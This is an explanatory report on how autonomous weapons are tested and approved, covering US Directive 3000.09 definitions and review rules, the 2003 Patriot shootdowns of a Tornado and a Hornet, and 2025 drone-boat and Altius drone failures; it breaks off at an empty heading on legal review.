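# Testing and verification of autonomous weapons: finding how they fail and judging their risk in combat

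## What is an autonomous weapon, and what counts as a failure?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. One example is Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that can find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself. Armed forces test these weapons to learn when they strike the wrong thing, stop working or are deceived, and to judge how likely each failure is in combat. Engineers analyse the design, run simulations and fly prototypes over instrumented ranges. Later, ordinary troops try the weapon in conditions resembling those of war.

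Most of the public record of this work is American, and the usual vocabulary comes from a US Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Other states need not follow it, and there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The American definitions could soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) then asked the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing. An earlier rewrite, in January 2023, left the central terms almost unchanged,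 judging by the wording that the Federation of American Scientists quoted from the original directive of November 2012.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets, largely regardless of how advanced the technology is. A *semi-autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may do other tasks itself, such as tracking and ranking possible targets, timing the shot and steering onto the target the operator picked. One example is AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before it dives on a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a person did most of the flying in earlier versions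 and gave up control only for the final dive, and the guidance could keep pursuing the selected target even if the radio link dropped.

An *autonomous weapon* does not need an operator to select its targets. The Harpy arguably qualifies. A newer example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no link to an operator. *Operator-supervised* weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. They select and engage targets by themselves, but are designed so that an operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones in these terms, with an "operator on the loop". The common shorthand distinguishes weapons with a human in the loop (semi-autonomous), on the loop (supervised) and out of the loop. If the operator does nothing, a supervised weapon goes ahead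 with its attack, whereas a semi-autonomous one does not attack because no target has been selected.

The Altius also shows that a weapon's hardware does little to determine whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target the drone identifies, so Just Security concludes that militaries are running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. In semi-autonomous mode, targeting tests mainly need to check whether the drone stays with the target its operator picked, while in autonomous mode they mainly need to check whether the drone picks the right target.

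The term "specific target group" does not always separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones clearly. The Department of Defense requires the group to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a particular model of tank. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it after six tanks that a scout has just photographed, but autonomous when sent to look for any tank of that model. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a swarm of drones sets out to attack a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered to take cover. It is unclear whether the operator's selection still covers each tank, which is now alone and may not be from that formation at all.

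Homing missiles pose an older version of the problem. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those whose seekers lock on only after launch, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will find only the chosen targets in front of it. The missile's category therefore depends partly on what the crew does, and testing the missile alone cannot confirm it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes counting the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Testers would then have to examine the software that proposes targets together with the munition that hits them.

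### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines failure as any loss of intended function or any inability to perform "as intended or designed". This is much broader than the everyday engineering sense, in which a machine fails when a part breaks. The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, confusing controls, lost communications, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. Under this definition, a munition that dives on an inflatable tank has failed even if every component works, and so has one whose operator misread the screen. The definition also includes a "perceived" loss of function, which on a plain reading covers a working weapon that its crew believes is broken.

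Under such a broad definition, a manufacturer can't excuse a miss because the enemy tricked the weapon or a soldier pressed the wrong button. Both will happen in combat, and a weapon that works only without them is of little use. The definition also makes testing a much larger task than checking for defects.

The directive exists to prevent one kind of failure, the *unintended engagement*, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. Many failures never lead to one, such as when a munition loses its engine over an empty field. Because the definition depends on what the humans intended, it arguably excludes a strike in which a commander picks a building on bad intelligence and the weapon hits that building exactly, however terrible the result. Tests of the weapon would not catch the commander's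 mistake.

The directive aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. This allows more than the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never engaging anything. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the directive contains no figure. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it ties the standard of testing to how bad an unintended engagement could be.

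### Reliability, effectiveness and safety

A weapon can fail in such different ways that "it passed its tests" means little unless we know what the tests were meant to show. Tests can be meant to show at least three things. *Reliability* means that the weapon works: the engine runs, the navigation works, and the fuze fires. *Effectiveness* means that it accomplishes the mission. *Safety*, in the sense that matters most here, means that it does not strike the wrong thing. The example of an invented loitering munition, the Tern, shows how a weapon can have some of these properties without the others.

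The Tern's users draw a box on a map, ten kilometres on a side, and launch. Inside the box, the Tern searches with a camera for one model of truck-mounted air-defence radar. An image classifier, trained by the Tern's makers on labelled photographs, gives every vehicle below a score between 0 and 1, and the Tern dives when a score passes a set threshold. If it finds no target within forty minutes, it disarms its warhead and ditches. The Tern is an autonomous weapon because nobody confirms the target, and a model of radar is a type of target rather than a specific group of targets.

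Suppose every component of the Tern works from launch to the end in 96 of 100 trial flights, which is decent reliability. With the threshold at 0.95, it also finds 80 of 100 radars parked in the open. Then the radar crews drape their vehicles in camouflage netting, and it finds only 15 in 100. The Tern is as reliable as before and harms no civilians, but it no longer does its job.

The engineers respond by lowering the threshold to 0.70, and the Tern now finds 70 of 100 netted radars. The price is that it also mistakes one civilian truck in a thousand for a radar. Whether this is safe depends on how many trucks it passes before it meets a real target. If the errors are independent from truck to truck, the chance of at least one mistaken dive after passing *n* trucks is

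1 − 0.999ⁿ

On a test range with five trucks, that comes to about 0.5 per cent. In a box crossed by a busy road, where the Tern might pass 400 trucks, it is about 33 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that mistakes one cement mixer for a radar will probably mistake the next one too, so the true risk could be higher or lower depending on the local traffic. Because the risk differs between the two places even though the software is identical, a claim about safety needs to specify a location and a use, while a claim about whether the fuze fires mostly does not.

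Raising the threshold to 1 would prevent every dive, mistaken or not, and produce the harmless but useless weapon that the glossary rules out as a goal. Bad fuzes would be a different problem from mistaken dives. They would ruin reliability and effectiveness but, if anything, reduce the immediate danger to bystanders, though an unexploded warhead could still injure someone who picked it up.

The Department of Defense's list of things to check before development begins puts reliability and effectiveness in one item, together with "suitability", which is roughly whether the system is practical for troops to use in service. Risks to non-targets are in a separate item. Separating them makes sense because the three claims need different test ranges. Testing reliability takes flying hours, testing effectiveness takes targets hidden the way an enemy would hide them, and testing safety takes large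 numbers of things that are not targets. A range with only ten radars on it can't test the Tern's safety, however many times the Tern flies there.

A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which a system fails, with a trigger, a mechanism and an effect. "The Tern hit a truck" describes only the effect. A description that engineers can use includes all three: low sun threw the shadow of a crane onto a cement mixer (trigger), the classifier scored the shape as an antenna (mechanism), and the Tern dived on the mixer (effect).

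### Four words for testing

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification. The Tern's specification might require it never to dive outside its box, to give up after forty minutes, and to accept at least 90 per cent of the radars and at most one in a thousand of the trucks in a reference set of photographs. Engineers can check these requirements one by one.

*Validation* is checking that the system is adequate for its real purpose, which includes questioning the specification itself. If the reference photographs show bare radars on desert sand, but the enemy covers its radars with nets and parks them under trees, the Tern can pass every verification check and still be the wrong weapon to buy. Simulations need validating too. Netting in a computer-generated scene must affect the classifier's scores in much the same way as real netting does, or ten thousand simulated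 flights will be a poor guide to a real one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises Pentagon policy as requiring verification and validation of any model or simulation that supports a decision, and accreditation for the specific use.

*Developmental testing* takes place during design, to find and fix faults and to check the specification. The Tern's engineers might fly it over the same radar forty times, varying only the netting or the height of the sun, and log the score on every pass. The share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly measures that component's performance, while the share of missions that end with a destroyed radar measures the whole system's effectiveness. Performance can be excellent even when effectiveness is very poor. Pentagon policy also brings testers in before there is anything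 to fly, while the requirements are still being drafted. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague, inconsistent or untestable. A tester cannot check a requirement such as "The Tern shall avoid civilian vehicles" until it includes a measurable limit, such as mislabelling no more than one truck in a thousand on a named set of photographs.

*Operational testing* has typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees it independently of the weapon programmes. For the Tern, an artillery battery with two weeks' training would plan its own boxes from patchy intelligence and launch in the rain against an opposing force equipped with nets, jammers and dummy radars. Such a trial can reveal faults that no set of photographs would. A tired lieutenant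 might draw the box across a motorway, for instance, and the 33 per cent calculated earlier would then apply in practice. Verification and validation can happen in either kind of trial, and the Department of Defense's guidebook calls for the stages to overlap rather than follow a strict order.

These terms also apply to other systems, but two features of autonomous weapons make the work they describe harder. The first is that no operator is there to correct mistakes. A drone pilot whose camera is dazzled by low sun will circle round and look again, and corrections like this make up for many flaws that testers never found. In the Tern, any such correction has to be in the software already, and the guidebook describes responsibility for safety as moving from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. The second feature is learned software. If a programmer has written a rule that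 the weapon may home only on radar pulses within a certain frequency band, a tester can read it and work out what should happen at a frequency nobody has tried. The Tern's classifier has no such rule, because training adjusted millions of numbers until its scores fitted the labelled photographs. The specification can set the scores it should reach on a given set of pictures, but testers cannot use it to predict how the classifier will treat a picture outside that set. They have to sample the *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which the weapon ought to work, and confidence in the result depends heavily on their *coverage*, meaning how much of that range they have tried. If no one has flown the Tern over a radar under fresh snow, testers cannot work out from the specification or the code what it would do there.

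## How have weapons with autonomous functions failed in trials and in combat?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, and killed three airmen. These are among the most fully documented public cases of failure in a weapon with autonomous functions. British and American inquiries examined the shootdowns, and a US Army psychologist later traced the faults back through two decades of test reports.

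The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system with a radar, a control van and several launchers. Its computer classifies every object the radar tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms.

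The psychologist John Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the contractor adapted the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its firing logic too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles leave a crew too little time to manage each step, and the Army continued to use it afterwards.

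### How a Patriot shot down the Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Tornado jet was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery then tried *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. The battery received no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator before either could eject.

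The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had obeyed their rules of engagement, but the British board of inquiry found faults almost everywhere else. The Patriot's programmers had based its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, not on the threat from Iraq. The criteria, which included the lack of an IFF reply, were so broad that a jet beginning its descent met them.

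The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground crew had tested the encrypted signal, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The crew therefore had no reason to use the procedure for returning with a failed IFF.

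The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing cause. But if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, it might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The codes were probably missing partly because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the friendly aircraft around them. The board called this "autonomous" operation, by which it meant cut off from headquarters. Its published summary describes the crew launching the missile but does not give the firing mode. Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode.

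Sources also differ on how long the crew had. The British figure is about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters for test design because a trained crew might question a track in a minute but would be unlikely to in ten seconds. The board thought that a delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

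### How a precaution led to the loss of the Hornet

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". A battery shot down the Navy Hornet in early April under this arrangement.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, and the system reported it as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a new type, the PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target. There was no ballistic missile,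 but the Hornet was close by, and the interceptor homed on it and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

Hawley does not mention the state of the Hornet's IFF. An IFF reply might not have helped, because the system engaged a track that was not the aircraft's.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. US Central Command's investigation also attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a December 2004 *Washington Post* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings.

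A short drill could have tested the standby arrangement, which no peacetime trial could have covered because it was only days old. With the missiles disconnected, a trainer could have put a false track on the screens, had the officer give the usual orders and watched what the launchers did.

### What earlier tests had found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. American units made eleven engagements in all, and the two friendly aircraft they shot down were 18 per cent of that total. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so two losses come to about one in every 20,000. If every flight carried that average risk, a trial in which 300 friendly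 aircraft flew past a battery would have had about a 1.5 per cent chance of a shootdown.

Testers did not need to wait for a shootdown to find the faults behind it, because the faults were much more common. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" in Iraq and had done so in many training exercises before the war. The panel said it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. It also criticised an operating method that was largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. That method would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

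Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and that warnings about it never reached the crews' training. He attributes this partly to the Army's culture. Apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had made the Army confident, and Patriot units taught "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened.

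The Army's test methods also contributed. Testers concentrated on hardware and software. Officials dismissed problems with human performance as training matters to fix later, but most were never fixed. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's known mistakes in classifying tracks, but according to Hawley, no test checked that assumption. By contrast, nothing suggests that anyone had found the Tornado's silent power failure before the accident. Engineers could have found it on a bench by cutting the power to each part of the IFF and seeing whether the warning lit. The Royal Air Force's reviewing commander later recommended a warning for every way the IFF could fail and a check with a control authority after every take-off.

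The same problems recurred in 2006, when the Army tested a software upgrade meant to correct many of the deficiencies from Iraq. Hawley's team took part as evaluators. Crews again engaged friendly tracks, and dropped tracks and lost network connections were again common. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded Patriot demanded more of its operators than the training standard required. This finding was mostly ignored in the request to release the upgrade. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

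*Machine Failing* (2024) examines four military cases, including the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. It puts much of the blame for these failures on how armed forces buy and develop software. The Navy at first blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, goes further and calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to an adversary design problems rather than operator problems. It calls for certification to expose them before the Pentagon awards a contract.

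The Hornet shootdown supports that argument fairly well, because the officer's order would have been harmless if the Patriot had asked for confirmation before firing from a launcher that had just come off standby. The argument fits the Tornado shootdown less well. Certifiers might have objected to the broad criteria for classifying a target as a missile, but they could hardly have foreseen that the battery would go to war without its radios, or that planners would route aircraft home without considering where the Patriots were.

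Identification equipment has remained a weak point. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the ship's IFF had broken down repeatedly in the preceding weeks and that Link 16, the network connecting ships and aircraft, had suffered regular outages. The ship's officers decided to fire, but an automatic air defence would have depended on the same faulty signals. Friendly fire also brought down American jets over Kuwait in 2026. Early coverage, including New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, was divided over whether a Kuwaiti Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, so the incident is too uncertain to count as another Patriot failure.

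### Drone boats off California

In 2025 the US Navy had a series of accidents while testing small self-driving boats off California. The boats are meant for surveillance and attack, but the people running the programme were not yet willing to put live ammunition on them. Several companies supplied the parts, including BlackSea Technologies, which built the 16-foot GARC. It could run autonomy software from either L3Harris or Anduril.

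In May, more than a dozen boats using Anduril's Lattice software stopped by themselves during an exercise because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats ashore at nine the next morning. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes this warning from a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

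Stopping is a sensible default for a boat that malfunctions in a trial, but in combat it would leave the boat drifting in front of the enemy and cause the mission to fail. The public accounts do not explain why the boats departed from their instructions. If the configuration was at fault, as the sailors' warning suggests, a rehearsal with two or three boats might have exposed it.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Another crew pulled the captain out unhurt. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

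Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), excerpted on the blog Isegoria, gives a fuller explanation. Safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that unlocked the drone's autonomy mode. The boat's L3Harris software then followed its rule of keeping 80 metres away from every other object, although the boat was still tied to the towboat. The towboat's captain could not take control. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee.

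This accident would not have happened without both the operator's mistake and a rule that was unsuitable for a boat under tow. Engineers could have found the conflict without a physical test by comparing the 80 metres with the length of the tow rope. They could also have tied a boat to the dock and sent it every available command, including the wrong ones.

In July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival makers, BlackSea and Saronic. Reuters obtained video of the crash and reported it in *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), published by Dawn. The footage shows one boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video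 Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

The cause of the collision is less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Two people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought the technology, paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

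No published account explains why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one. Testers could have checked for this failure cheaply by anchoring an old hull in a boat's path and seeing whether the boat steered round it. The boats came from different makers and were supposed to operate together, so each maker's trials of its own boat would not have been enough.

### Crashes and jamming of Anduril's drones

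Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in 2025 during Air Force tests at Eglin in Florida. One fell about 8,000 feet after an aircraft launched it, and the other spiralled down in a separate test, according to Mid Bay News. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the tests took place. Neither crash has a published cause, so it is unclear how the drones failed, and the crashes may have had nothing to do with autonomy. The same is true of an Anduril interceptor drone that crashed in Oregon in August and started a 22-acre fire. The engine of the company's unmanned fighter was also damaged that month, but the damage was mechanical.

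Anduril told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. In a blog post, it said "we do fail … a lot" and presented failure as the purpose of testing. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, its example was a software fault, found during routine checks at a separate site, that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously.

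This defence is partly reasonable. A company that pushes its drones to their limits will crash more of them than one that flies gentle demonstrations. A list of crashes is therefore poor evidence of a weapon's quality, but so is the number of hours flown. To judge the Altius, one would need to know how many flights failed, under what conditions, and whether the company fixed the faults before delivering the drone to customers.

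Failures after delivery to customers are harder to explain as part of the design process. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using the Altius drone in 2024 because Russian jamming often cut its communications and the drone could not hit its targets, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones struck a significant number of Russian targets. Both statements could be true, and neither includes a success rate. A trial under heavy jamming could have shown the weakness before the drone was sent to Ukraine, if the testers had a good idea of what Russian jammers were doing at the time.

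### The failure modes

The table sorts the cases by failure mode. The Patriot shootdowns and the drone-boat accidents each had several causes, so some appear more than once. The last column is a judgement about what testers could reasonably have tried beforehand.

| Failure mode and case | Trigger | Mechanism | Effect | How it came to light | Would a feasible test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
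| **Perception:** Tornado, 2003 | Jet descends towards a battery without answering IFF | Broad criteria match the jet to an anti-radiation missile | Patriot destroys the jet; two die | British and American inquiries | Yes. Operational tests had already shown misclassified tracks |
| **Navigation and communications:** Patriot battery, 2003 | Battery deploys before its radio equipment arrives | Crew lack Mode 1 codes and a wide view of friendly aircraft | Crew are less likely to recognise the Tornado | British inquiry | Yes, an exercise with the links removed |
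| **Software integration:** drone boat, July 2025 | Software glitch during a demonstration | Onboard systems and outside autonomy software reportedly stop communicating properly | Boat stalls in the path of another | During the trial; one unnamed source for the mechanism | Probably, if testers had broken the connection on purpose |
| **Interaction between systems:** Hornet, 2003 | Electromagnetic interference | Radar reports a false missile; the interceptor's seeker finds a real jet nearby | Patriot destroys the jet; one dies | Military investigations and Hawley | Partly. Testers could have injected false tracks, but this exact sequence was hard to foresee |
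| **Interaction between systems:** drone boats, July 2025 | One maker's boat stalls | The other maker's boat does not avoid it; reason unpublished | Collision | During the trial, on video | Yes, an anchored hull in the boat's path |
| **Enemy action:** Altius in Ukraine, by 2024 | Russian jamming | Drone loses communications | Missed targets; the SBU stops using it | In combat | Probably, in trials against realistic jamming |
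| **Operator misunderstanding:** Hornet, 2003 | Order to bring launchers to "ready" | In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once | Launch that the officer did not intend | Military investigations and Hawley | Yes, a drill with the missiles disconnected |
| **Operator slip:** drone boat, June 2025 | Mistaken command from the dock | Lock releases; software tries to get 80 metres from the boat towing it | Support boat capsizes | During the trial, then a safety investigation | Yes, wrong commands sent to a boat tied to the dock |

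## What must be shown before such a weapon is fielded, and who decides?

Before the Pentagon fields a new autonomous weapon, three senior officials normally have to approve it twice. The first approval comes before formal development, roughly when the preliminary design is settled. The second comes before fielding, which means giving troops the weapon for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. Under Directive 3000.09, a prototype that troops use in operations counts as fielded, so a programme can't avoid the second approval by calling its weapon experimental.

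Three officials must agree before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The operational test office has no vote. It sits on the working group that advises the officials, and it judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for rigorous and realistic testing, but nothing in the directive stops the officials from approving a weapon over its objections.

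### Which weapons need senior review

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, and that fire only at materiel (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and unmanned vessels, again only against materiel;
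- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The Tern, the hypothetical radar-hunting munition, would need senior review because nobody supervises it and it isn't defending anything. A Patriot battery that guards an air base against ballistic missiles in automatic mode appears to be exempt. The exemption makes sense because incoming missiles leave crews so little time. But it also allows the kind of weapon with the best-documented fatal failures, the 2003 shootdowns of the Tornado and the Hornet, to enter service without review by the three officials.

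Exempt weapons must still be tested, because the Department of Defense applies its testing rules to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however it buys them and whether or not the central test offices oversee them. The exemption removes the requirement that senior officials from outside the programme jointly decide whether the plans and results are good enough.

The first exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, not on what the weapon can do. Whether a drone like the Altius needs senior review may therefore depend on which modes its buyers plan to use. Commanders in the field may not later use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval.

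The directive does not cover some systems, including mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last group probably includes most software that proposes targets for people to approve. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, commercial AI models can now help troops identify likely targets in conflicts such as the war with Iran. If officials treat such a model as an office tool rather than part of a weapon system, the directive's testing rules do not apply to it.

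### What the officials check

The two reviews cover similar topics, but the first is mostly about designs and plans, and the second is mostly about what the programme has built and tested.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgement** | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, tactics and training allow this |
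| **Time and place** | The weapon is designed to finish engagements within the limits its commanders intend, or else to stop or ask an operator | No separate check |
| **Non-targets** | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate check |
| **Failures** | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cyber protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
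| **Testing** | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed these qualities, and have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| **Operators** | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| **AI** | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Use of the weapon will be consistent with those principles |
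| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Only the first review has a separate item on risks to non-targets, and at that stage there may be no weapon to test. For the Tern, officials would be considering a claim that the design will rarely mistake a truck for a radar. The second review comes after testers have flown the Tern and measured how often it makes this mistake, but no item specifically calls for that figure. Officials could still ask for it, since the testing has to be in keeping with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement and the lawyers will want to know. But a separate item would make the figure harder to overlook.

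The wording on test results is also weaker than it looks. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must "assess" its performance, reliability and effectiveness, which they can do even if the results are terrible. The tests must "have demonstrated" something only when a weapon is reprogrammed. The officials can refuse a weapon that did badly, but the directive sets no threshold for doing so.

The emphasis on reprogramming makes sense if one expects testing to miss some failures. If a weapon starts attacking cement mixers during a war, engineers need to be able to correct its classifier quickly. Each correction also changes the weapon somewhat, and a large enough change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new senior review.

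In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. On a literal reading, a waiver removes the senior review and its checks, so the three officials would no longer have to examine the test results before troops used the weapon. The programme would still have to test the weapon and have lawyers review it, because other parts of the directive require both.

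### How much confidence is sufficient?

Under the general standard, testing, together with training and tactics, must provide "sufficient confidence" in three things. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. It must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commanders intend, or else stop or request further instructions. It must also be robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences.

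To turn this into a pass mark, someone would have to choose at least two numbers: the highest failure rate that is acceptable, and how sure the testers must be that the true rate is below it. The directive gives neither. Suppose that the Tern passes 2,000 civilian trucks in trials and dives on one of them. One official, who has a limit of one in a thousand in mind, approves it. Another works out what the observed rate would mean for a box in which the Tern passes 400 trucks, assuming again that the errors are independent:

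1 − 0.9995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The second official refuses to accept an 18 per cent chance of hitting a truck on each flight. Both officials have followed the directive, and they agree about the test results.

Leaving out the numbers is defensible, because a single limit would make little sense for both a weapon that defends a warship in the open ocean and one that searches for vehicles near a town. But without a written limit, officials can choose one after they have seen the results, when the money is spent and the troops are waiting. Setting a limit for each weapon and each use before the trials begin would avoid both problems. The directive allows for this by providing for work on minimum thresholds, but it does not make such limits a condition of approval.

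The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that is not AI. Responsibility for the AI parts is divided between the under secretary and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. They work together on testable versions of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and the officer also issues guidance on how to test AI. The Tern's classifier, the part most likely to pick the wrong target, is one of these AI parts. As NOTUS writes, the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. It does require developmental and operational tests to show that the AI is robust according to its design requirements, so how much the tests prove depends on how good those requirements are.

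Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. According to DefenseScoop, the department has disclosed little about how it has used the directive or which weapons have gone through review. There is therefore no public example of a test record that officials found sufficient or insufficient.

### What the lawyers need from the testers

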